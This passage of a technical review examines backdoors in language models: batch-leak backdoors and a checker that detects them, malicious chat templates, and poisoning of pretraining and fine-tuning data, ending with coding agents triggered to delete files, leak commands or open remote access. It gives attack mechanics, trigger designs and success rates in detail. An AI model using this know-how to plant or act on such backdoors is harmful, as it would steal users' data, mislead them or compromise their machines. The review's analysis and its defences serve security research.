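- **Read.** The model copies the victim's output into the attacker's row. The victim still gets the normal answer and has nothing to notice.
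- **Replace.** The model copies the attacker's output into the victim's row.
- **Steer.** The model shifts the internal activity in the victim's row towards a behaviour the attacker chose.

Suppose the model is choosing between "yes" and "no" for both users. These are the scores for the two words, in that order:

| Attack | Attacker's scores | Victim's scores | Victim's most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
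| None | (5, 1) | (2, 4) | No |
| Read | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | No |
| Replace | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | Yes |
| Steer, adding 1 to "yes" | (5, 1) | (3, 4) | No |
| Steer, adding 3 to "yes" | (5, 1) | (5, 4) | Yes |

Reading and replacing are deterministic because, once the check succeeds, they only copy numbers, whatever the model has calculated. Steering is probabilistic because the result depends on the scores the victim's request would have produced without steering. In the last row, the model would still say "no" 27% of the time if it picked words according to their probabilities. A real steering attack also acts on an earlier layer, so the attacker can't calculate in advance how much the final scores will change.

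Küchler and colleagues treat reading and replacing as 100% effective by definition and ran no experiments on them. That figure covers only the copying, and the trigger check could still fail. The check adds up some numbers that the first layer stores for a prompt's opening words, then compares the sum with a value the attacker calculated beforehand. An ordinary prompt could give the same sum, and nobody has measured how often that happens. The stored numbers also depend on the weights, so fine-tuning that changes them would probably disable the trigger. This backdoor therefore lacks the protection against retraining that Langford and colleagues proved for theirs.

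The read attack gives the attacker the victim's answer but not the question. An attacker who also used steering could make the model repeat the question before answering it, and so receive both.

The attacker can choose the output but has little control over who receives it, because the server assigns requests to batches. Küchler and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attack a particular individual. If a server sorts 1,000 waiting requests at random into batches of 32, the attacker's request has about a 3% chance of landing in the same batch as a particular victim's. If the backdoor copies only one of the other 31 rows, the chance of copying that victim's is 0.1%. The example implementation also assumes that the attacker's request comes first in the batch and the victim's second. The attack is much better suited to collecting strangers' requests or sending them phishing messages.

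In Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, reading and replacing together add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Steering needs additional space to store the direction or weight changes it uses.

### How reliably steering works

To measure steering, Küchler and colleagues took 100 random samples of web text and paired each with the output they wanted. They fine-tuned one or two MLP layers on these pairs for 10 full passes through the data and kept the rest of the model fixed. The backdoor stores the difference between the old and new weights and applies it only when the trigger appears. This is broader than adding one fixed vector, because the effect of a weight change varies with the input.

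They tested four goals on three models and tried seven choices of layer for each. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets:

| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Ask for context and repeat the question | 59–93% (8%) | 86–99% (6%) | 63–95% (5%) |
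| Refuse to help | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Say it must report the user to security | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

On Gemma, the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of layer. When the goal was refusal, the success rates for the seven options were 9%, 21%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 78% and 100%, so an attacker who picked one at random would succeed about half the time on average. For the security threat, the median of the seven was only 12%.

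Küchler and colleagues argue that this spread doesn't help the defender much, because an attacker can try every layer and keep the best one. That's a fair point, since the attacker can test the model before releasing it and each attempt needs only 100 examples. But the best of seven scores may be partly luck, because the same samples are used to choose the layer and to report its score. With 100 samples, luck could account for a few points, though not for the difference between 9% and 100%. Even a perfect score on 100 samples is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

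An attacker might not need to search for the best layers to change, because changing the second and third together succeeded at least 78% of the time for every goal on all three models. But that pair was picked after seeing the results, so it might do worse on a fourth model.

Another weakness is that the refusal test counted any output containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, even if it went on to help. The unmodified Qwen model already used the word 29% of the time, so Qwen's worst result of 40% is a gain of only 11 percentage points.

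### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built a defence called the Batch Isolation Checker. Before anyone deploys the model, it traces which users' inputs could affect each number in the computation graph. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use it.

The checker labels every value with the lowest and highest numbers of the users who could have influenced it. With two users, every value in the first user's input starts as (1, 1) and every value in the second user's input starts as (2, 2). The model's weights belong to no user, so they get the neutral pair (∞, −∞).

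The checker then follows the graph one operation at a time. When an operation combines several values, the result gets the smallest of their minimums and the largest of their maximums. If the model multiplies the first user's data, marked (1, 1), by a weight, marked (∞, −∞), the result is still (1, 1). Combining data from both users gives (1, 2).

At the end, the checker compares the labels on each user's output with the expected ones. This is what happens if the first user is an attacker using the read attack:

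| Point in the graph | First user's row | Second user's row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| After the model's ordinary layers | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| After an operation that can copy the second row into the first | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |

The first user's output should have the labels (1, 1) but doesn't, so the model fails the check. The operation copies the victim's row only when the trigger appears, but the checker accounts for everything the operation could do, whether or not the trigger is present.

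Two labels are enough for a batch of any size. With three users, you can't tell from the pair (1, 3) whether the second user contributed, but at least two users did, which is enough to show a leak. Later operations can't hide the leak, since combining values can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum.

### Leaks in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from a public collection on Hugging Face. It took less than 30 minutes per file on an ordinary server without a graphics card. It proved that 361 files kept users separate and found leaks in 269. The remaining 1,050 files, or 63%, produced neither result, presumably because they failed one of the earlier steps. The checker needs all the data sizes, has to find which dimension separates the users, and needs a rule for every operation in the graph.

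The leaks came from dynamic quantisation, a common way to save memory and computation, not from planted backdoors. Quantisation here rounds the model's internal values to 256 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest value. In the leaking files, the smallest and largest values are taken from the whole batch. For example, if one user's values run from 0 to 2.55, the levels are 0.01 apart and 1.234 becomes 1.23. If another user's request adds a value of 25.5 to the batch, the levels are 0.1 apart and 1.234 becomes 1.2, so the first user's output depends slightly on the second user's request.

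Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues later exploited it in *Quantamination* (2026) without changing the model. In tests with two users in a batch, an attacker who knew the model recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens by comparing the effect on their own output with the effect each possible token would have. Foerster and colleagues note that differences in hardware and software would make the attack harder on a real service. The leak disappears if the software calculates a separate range for each token, which many programs for serving language models already do by default. One mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, still shared the range across the batch by default when Foerster and colleagues surveyed it.

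The checker reads only models in ONNX, an open file format for computation graphs, and can't handle models in which the size of the data depends on its content. Its proofs hold only for the input sizes checked. A backdoor could activate at another size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every version an operator deploys. They assume that the server and the software that compiles the graph can be trusted, and they don't consider leaks through timing.

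The checker looks only for leaks between users. The backdoors that Langford et al. and Briglia et al. built would pass, because the trigger and the altered output are in the same user's row and the labels stay at (1, 1) throughout. A signature on the file also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher had added before signing.

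## Changing the chat template and leaving the weights alone

The backdoors described so far change a model's weights or the operations that use them. An attacker can instead change the text that the model reads. The chat template is a convenient place to do this because every conversation passes through it before reaching the model.

### What a chat template does

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template turns a conversation into a single text for the model. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for instructions on how the model should behave. The template joins these messages, with special markers that show where each one starts and who wrote it. It often ends the text with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, since the model might otherwise continue the user's message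 instead of answering it.

Each model learns a particular format in training and performs much worse with the wrong markers, so publishers supply a template with the model. Templates also have to handle tools, images and optional reasoning, so most use a templating language with conditions and loops. The software runs the template at every request, and the conditions can test whether a message contains an image or a certain phrase.

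When people run models on their own machines, the template usually arrives inside a GGUF file, which contains the weights, usually compressed, and metadata that includes the template as text. Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Model developers typically release only the full-size weights and let the community make the GGUF files.

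Suppose someone adds a harmless rule to a template. If the user's message contains "in plain words", the rule puts an instruction to mention tea at the top of the text.

| Stage | Ordinary question | Question with "in plain words" |
|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | A question about the capital of Peru | The same question and the phrase |
| What the template adds | Markers | Markers and an instruction to mention tea |
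| What the model reads | The question with markers | The instruction, then the question with markers |
| What the user gets | Lima | Lima, and a remark about tea |

The user sees only the first and last rows. A filter that checks the user's message before the template runs finds nothing unusual. The instruction appears in the system role, which the model is trained to treat as authoritative, and nothing in the model's input shows that the instruction didn't come from the application's developer.

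### Who looks for the trigger

Two studies first published in February 2026 used templates to plant backdoors. In the design by Fogel and colleagues, the template looks for the trigger. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template makes from a conversation $m$, the altered template makes

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} p \oplus T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

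where $p$ is the hidden instruction and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the same instruction to every request: give a certain label if the text contains the trigger. The model therefore has to find the trigger itself.

The first design is clearly better at preserving clean performance. Without the trigger, the model reads exactly the same text as before, so the template can't affect the answer. Fogel and colleagues still measured accuracy differences of up to 1.2 percentage points between the two templates, but these must come from something else in the test set-up. BadTemplate adds the extra instruction to every request, which can change ordinary answers.

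In tests on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, BadTemplate worked best with the trigger at the end of the text and worst with it in the middle, whereas a text search finds a phrase equally well anywhere. A model could in principle recognise a topic or a tone, which a simple search can't, but Wang and colleagues tested only fixed strings.

Neither attack needs training data, a graphics card or access to the victim's machine. Fogel and colleagues write that anyone with their script can alter a file in under a minute. One of their hidden instructions has 17 words, or roughly 20 to 25 tokens. When the trigger appears, it adds about 2% to a 1,000-token request. BadTemplate adds a similarly short sentence to every request.

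### How often the attacks work

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families. In one attack, the trigger was a request to answer precisely, and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, plausible or not, and the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the user gets.

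The target output of the other attack was an exact string, a particular web address that the model had to include when the user asked for references. The model included it 91% of the time on average when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the output that browsers don't display, and 68% when the model had to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The last two averages are probably less precise than they would be if the 200 and 100 prompts per model were all separate tests. All 18 success rates for the undisplayed address are multiples of 5%, and all 18 for the encoded one are multiples of 20%, which would be very unlikely with that many separate tests. Each rate may be based on as few as 20 distinct results for the undisplayed address and five for the encoded one.

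Wang and colleagues tested six open models on five tasks in which the model picks a label. They also tested three models that they class as closed. Nobody outside the provider can change a closed model's template, so they put the same instruction in the system message instead. These are some of the success rates with a two-letter trigger:

| Task | Labels | Rate expected without an attack | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Gemini-2.5-flash |
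|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 88.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Spam messages | 2 | 50% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| News topics | 4 | 25% | 76.5% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7.1% | 34.5% | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Product reviews | 6 | 16.7% | 46.3% | 35.6% | 99.8% |

The figures in the third column are high because the test sets include texts that already belong to the target class. Yi-34B scored 74% on the spam task, but if it labelled all the target-class messages correctly, the trigger changed only about half of the others. Four of the 60 results on open models were at or below the rate expected without an attack.

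BadTemplate usually had little effect on clean performance, but Mistral-Small's accuracy on spam fell from 77.25% to 51.75%, while the attack's success rate was 99.75%. A model that gave the target label to nearly every message, with or without the trigger, would get about the same scores. Wang and colleagues report no false-trigger rate, so this result may not show a working backdoor.

Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, on two benchmarks in which the hidden instruction directed the model to use its tools for an attacker's purpose:

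| Model | AgentDojo, with the trigger | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. The paper's abstract describes the attack as bypassing every defence in the benchmarks. One defence cut Mistral's rate on the second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. These defences target instructions hidden in web pages or tool outputs, so it's not surprising that they did little against an instruction in the system message.

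In a more realistic demonstration, a web-browsing agent had to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was wording from the payment form, which the agent sees on any such purchase. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the made-up card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials where it didn't reach the payment form.

### Are more capable models more exposed?

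A weight edit can force a token's score up, but a template can only ask. The attack therefore depends on the model following the hidden instruction, and both studies conclude that models that follow instructions better are more exposed. Fogel and colleagues' results for Llama and Qwen support this only in part:

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy with the attack | Visible address | Encoded address |
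|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.6% | 10.2% | 64% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% | 89% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 9.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% | 100% | 80% |

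Within each generation, the larger models gave more wrong answers under attack. But the newer Qwen3-4B still answered two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with a sixth for Qwen2.5-3B. Phi-4-mini also resisted slightly better than Phi-3.1-mini. Success at producing the encoded address showed no clear trend with size, although larger models might be expected to do better at this harder task.

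Qwen3-8B also had the lowest attack success rates on both agent benchmarks. Fogel and colleagues read its reasoning on AgentDojo and found that in about 46% of the failed attacks it considered only the user's task, while in another 28% it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. It rarely refused the hidden instruction outright. They conclude that its resistance is a by-product of how it reasons, not a safety feature. That may be right, but the attack still works less often on this model.

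The paper also cites SORRY-Bench as support, but that benchmark measures refusals of unsafe requests rather than instruction-following, and the cited table contains refusal rates from a different experiment. The paper acknowledges that its study doesn't establish a causal link.

BadTemplate provides stronger evidence for the claim. The attack's success rate was at least 91% in all 30 tests on the three models classed as closed, but ranged from 6% to 100% on the open models. Llama-70B was also more vulnerable than Llama-8B in eight out of ten comparisons. Both exceptions involved product reviews, and Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with long texts. This doesn't explain why the attack succeeded less often on Llama-70B in those tests than on the 7-billion-weight Deepseek model, where its success rate reached 78.8%.

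These attacks work only if the model follows instructions well enough, so larger models in a family are often more vulnerable. The data don't support a broader rule. The main tests in both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how current models would respond.

### Whether the altered template runs at all

Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Success rates for the web address in the other three engines differed from those in llama.cpp by about four percentage points on average. The researchers argue that the choice of engine offers no protection because each one runs the template before the model.

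That holds only if the engine uses the template in the file. When someone loads a GGUF file from Hugging Face into Ollama, the default is to pick from a list of common templates, using the one in the file only to guide the choice, according to a guide by Hugging Face. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a forum user reports a Gemma 4 file that still contained its long, correct template while Ollama used a short generic one. An altered template might never run in such a case. This protection is an accidental side effect of compatibility handling, and replacing the template can also break features that the model needs.

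### Finding and removing the change

Inspecting the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because they haven't changed. In both studies, researchers uploaded altered templates to Hugging Face, and its automated checks raised no warning. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face didn't consider the issue a vulnerability, and that LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said users were responsible for choosing trusted models.

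The simplest defence is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the publisher's original. This catches both designs, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or run the model. The defender should use the file itself because Hugging Face's page shows the template from only one GGUF file in a collection, and the others may differ.

A defender who has no original template for comparison has to judge whether the template looks malicious. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each, and it flagged them in only 15 of the 200 attempts. Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner for templates that test the user's message and then add a system instruction. The scanner would also need to look for fixed instructions, since BadTemplate's template doesn't test the user's message.

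Fogel and colleagues object that comparison would raise too many false alarms across a whole hub, because many people customise templates for good reasons. But they also count only 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, which one person could read in under seven weeks at five minutes each. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, did something similar for the software company Splunk in January 2026. He narrowed about 156,000 GGUF models to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found none malicious. *Canary*, an anonymous audit, claims to have found, among 185,000 models, four templates that secretly change a model's output. The one it names is in a collection with "test" in its title, so it may be an experiment.

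The operator can also ignore the template in the file and supply a trusted copy. In llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, a format the operator sets explicitly takes priority over the one in the file, according to *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*. A trusted template removes the backdoor completely if the weights are clean. The copy must match the model, because a generic replacement can cause the problems that the Gemma user noticed.

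An operator can also log the final text that the model receives after the template has run, since a log of users' messages lacks whatever the template added. Anyone who read even one logged request would see BadTemplate's instruction. The instruction in Fogel and colleagues' design appears only in triggered requests, so a few samples would probably miss it. To catch it, the operator can also run each conversation through a trusted template and flag any difference between the two texts before the model answers. Even without this check, limits on what an agent may do can contain the damage.

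## Training on a small number of poisoned examples

Most of the attacks described so far need write access to a model's files. An attacker who can only contribute training data has to plant the backdoor in that data. Poisoning a tenth of the data, as in BadNets, would be impractical for a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data.

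### Why a few examples can be enough

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the output in each example becomes more likely. For an ordinary word, many of these adjustments cancel out, because the word is followed by different text in different examples. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so their adjustments all move the weights in the same direction.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. When the trigger is present, let the probability of the target output be

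$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-5)}}$$

With $w = 0$, the target's probability $p$ is 0.7%. Each poisoned example raises $w$ by $0.1(1-p)$, so the increase is largest while the target is still unlikely. A clean example that contains the trigger lowers $w$ by $0.1p$, and a clean example without it leaves $w$ unchanged.

| Poisoned examples | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target output | 0.7% | 5% | 22% | 50% | 79% | 93% |

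Adding a million clean examples without the trigger wouldn't change this table, so with a rare trigger the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. If the trigger is a common word that appears in 20 clean examples for every poisoned one, the pushes balance when $1-p = 20p$. The probability then settles at about 5%, however many examples the attacker adds at that ratio, because it depends on the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger.

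In a real model, the weights that link the trigger to the attacker's output also encode everything else the model has learned, so training on clean examples can gradually weaken that link. A real model can also use the surrounding text to distinguish poisoned uses of a common word from ordinary ones.

### Poisoning pretraining data

During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who gets documents into that text pays almost nothing, because the developer pays for the training.

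Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

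The study's standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per model weight. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 620,000 |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Training the two smaller models on half or twice the standard amount of clean data made little difference to its success. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length.

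The study tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so it doesn't show exactly where the threshold lies. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and 250 documents may not be enough for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a large dataset protects a model by diluting the poison.

The study is much weaker evidence for precise control because the backdoor produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as noticeable degradation, and the successful backdoors raised perplexity by over 200. Almost any nonsense raises this score, but an attacker who wants the model to output a particular command needs every token to be right. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining.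 They couldn't have tested a backdoor that removes refusals at that stage, because a model without safety training often completes harmful text anyway.

Souly and colleagues also tried a more controlled target, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-finished copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen. Switching languages is better evidence of control than producing gibberish, but it is still a broad behaviour rather than an exact string.

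The number of poisoned texts needed isn't completely constant, because it also depends on how they are spread through training. A model processes its training texts in batches and updates its weights once per batch. In one test that used fully poisoned batches of 1,024 texts, the backdoor needed four of them, or about 4,100 poisoned texts, to work well. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned texts, so putting many in one batch partly wastes them. An attacker who posts documents on the web can't control the batches, but random scattering is already close to the best arrangement for the attack.

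Getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That 0.27% is well over a thousand times the poisoned share of the training data in the 13-billion-weight experiment. However, a developer's filters might remove documents full of random tokens, and Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

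The backdoor also has to survive the rest of training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples of answering in English, even to German questions, reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the target behaviour. Safety training similarly opposes a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but it might not affect one that changes what a model says about a company. The researchers say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training.

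### Poisoning fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and attackers can exploit it in two ways. A contractor can slip poisoned examples into a company's dataset, or an attacker can download an open model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and publish the result. The second attacker pays for the training but can choose every setting and test the backdoor before release.

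Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. They matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and a refusal as its answer, then varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The amount of harmless data again made little difference. They fitted this formula to the success rates, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

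$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs only about three more for a dataset a hundred times larger. These figures are rough, since the researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

Training settings can matter more than dataset size. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its earlier value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, so a contractor who doesn't know the learning rate can't calculate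 how many to supply.

The order of the examples matters too. On Llama, poisoned examples scattered at random worked best. Those at the beginning of training mostly failed, because later clean training removed the backdoor. Those at the end worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the rate fell towards zero.

The effect on ordinary performance depends on the comparison. Souly and colleagues tested a model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and refused all those without a trigger, although it also complied with 7% that contained a similar-looking phrase. They compared it with the original model and with one that had the same amount of fine-tuning but no poison:

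| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The unpoisoned fine-tune scored even lower on the three knowledge tests, so the poison doesn't explain the drop in scores. Some of the drop came from models no longer answering in the required format. But a user comparing the poisoned model with the original would still notice a change.

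### Using the prompt as the trigger

The poisoned examples above have wrong or harmful answers, which a careful reviewer might spot. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes ProAttack, which keeps every answer correct. It targets text classifiers whose input begins with an instruction, such as a question about the sentiment of the sentence that follows. The attacker uses one wording of the instruction for some examples from the target class and a different wording for all other examples. The model can then learn to associate the first wording with the target class.

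Whoever controls the instruction at run time controls the trigger. In an application with a fixed instruction, users never see that instruction, and the backdoor can activate without anything unusual in their own text.

Several results came from very small datasets, with 16 examples per class in four tasks and 24 in the fifth. These are the success rates:

| Task | GPT-Neo, 2 poisoned | GPT-Neo, 6 poisoned | GPT-Neo, 10 poisoned | BERT, 6 poisoned |
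|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 52.2% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 84.2% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 63.4% | 63.8% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Offensive posts | 51.9% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.8% |
| Grammatical sentences | 70.9% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 91.5% |
| Question types | 63.9% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

The paper's text reports that six poisoned examples gave over 95% success on MR with GPT-Neo, but its table gives 63.8%. In the tasks with 16 examples per class, six examples make up 37.5% of the target class, and nearly a fifth of the whole dataset when there are two classes. So the result doesn't show that six examples would work in a dataset of 10,000.

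They might not, because if the text alone makes the correct label obvious, the model has little to gain from the trigger. In the toy model, $p$ is then close to 1, so the push $0.1(1-p)$ is close to 0. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes the same problem, where models never learn to use the trigger if the poisoned examples are easy to classify. ProAttack's tiny datasets probably helped it, because a model that has barely learned the task still makes many mistakes that the trigger can correct.

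Zhao and colleagues also reached success rates of 99% to 100% on three full-sized datasets, but with more poisoned examples. Their models, including BERT and GPT-Neo, have at most 1.3 billion weights and only had to pick a label, so these results are weak evidence about free-form output from current models.

A later, extended version of the work also covers summaries of radiology reports. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the researchers propose LoRA as a defence, arguing that planting a backdoor requires updating all the weights. LoRA did lower ProAttack's success rate substantially, as long as its rank stayed low. But planting a backdoor doesn't always require updating all the weights, because Yu and colleagues used LoRA to plant the backdoors they studied. LoRA may help mainly against attacks with correct labels,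 where the link between trigger and output is harder to learn. The researchers say the defence needs more study against attacks with wrong labels.

### Training on the word "Sure"

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether a model can learn to give harmful answers without seeing one in the fine-tuning data. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a one-word trigger with only the word "Sure" as the answer. The researchers also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal, and ordinary harmless examples.

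In one study, the training datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The answer in each poisoned example was the single word "Sure". After training with about 50 poisoned examples, two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, began nearly every answer to a request containing the trigger with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases, they then went beyond that word and gave harmful content. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

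The answers that began with "Sure" but contained nothing harmful resemble the safety fallback in edited models. Tan and colleagues describe "Sure" as a gate that opens the way to harmful output. Alternatively, the training may have weakened refusals more generally when the trigger was present, and "Sure" may have been only one sign of this. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

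GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" nearly every time, but it ended its responses there, and its rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Tan and colleagues credit its stronger safety training. A simpler explanation is that the model exactly copied the training examples, which all end after "Sure". The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the researchers used a fixed learning rate for Llama and OpenAI's automatic settings for GPT-3.5.

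The choice of trigger had little effect on success. But with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, models trained with the common word "make" as the trigger used "Sure" more erratically on untriggered requests than models trained with rare triggers. Based on the toy model, this may be because a common word has other uses that compete with the backdoor.

A filter that looks only for harmful answers would miss these examples, but anyone who sorted the data by answer would notice dozens of harmful requests that all end in the same word and have the same one-word answer. Tan and colleagues also tried a version with no harmful requests in the training data. The models began to say "Sure" reliably at about 150 poisoned examples, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

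### A demonstration with ten examples

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, reported compromising an open model with even fewer examples. According to Digital Trends, fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples made the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

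This was a demonstration without a measured success rate. The press account doesn't say how many times she tested the model, how often it wrote the flawed code, how it performed otherwise or what trigger, if any, she used. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* quotes her as calling it a real backdoor, but these reports give no false-trigger rate, so they don't show whether the flaw appeared only when she wanted it.

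Ten examples could still plausibly be enough. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can raise the learning rate or repeat the examples, and Lazarus planted a fixed string in one model with 23 examples. Insecure code is also a broad target, because many different programs can contain the same kind of flaw.

### Why coding agents needed more

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task, making a coding agent issue a specific, correctly formatted tool call when it came across a trigger in a file's name or contents. A tool call is a structured instruction that the agent's software executes. The three target actions were deleting the working files, leaking the user's commands and giving an attacker remote access to the machine.

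The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on records of about 2,400 successfully completed tasks. They added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned records (25% or 50% of that number). For each poisoned record, they added a matching one without the trigger, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings.

They then tested the agents on new tasks of the kind used in training, and on five public code repositories unlike the training data:

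| Model | Target action | Similar tasks, 25% | New repositories, 25% | Similar tasks, 50% | New repositories, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Delete files | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| 4B | Leak commands | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4B | Remote access | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 9B | Delete files | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| 9B | Leak commands | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
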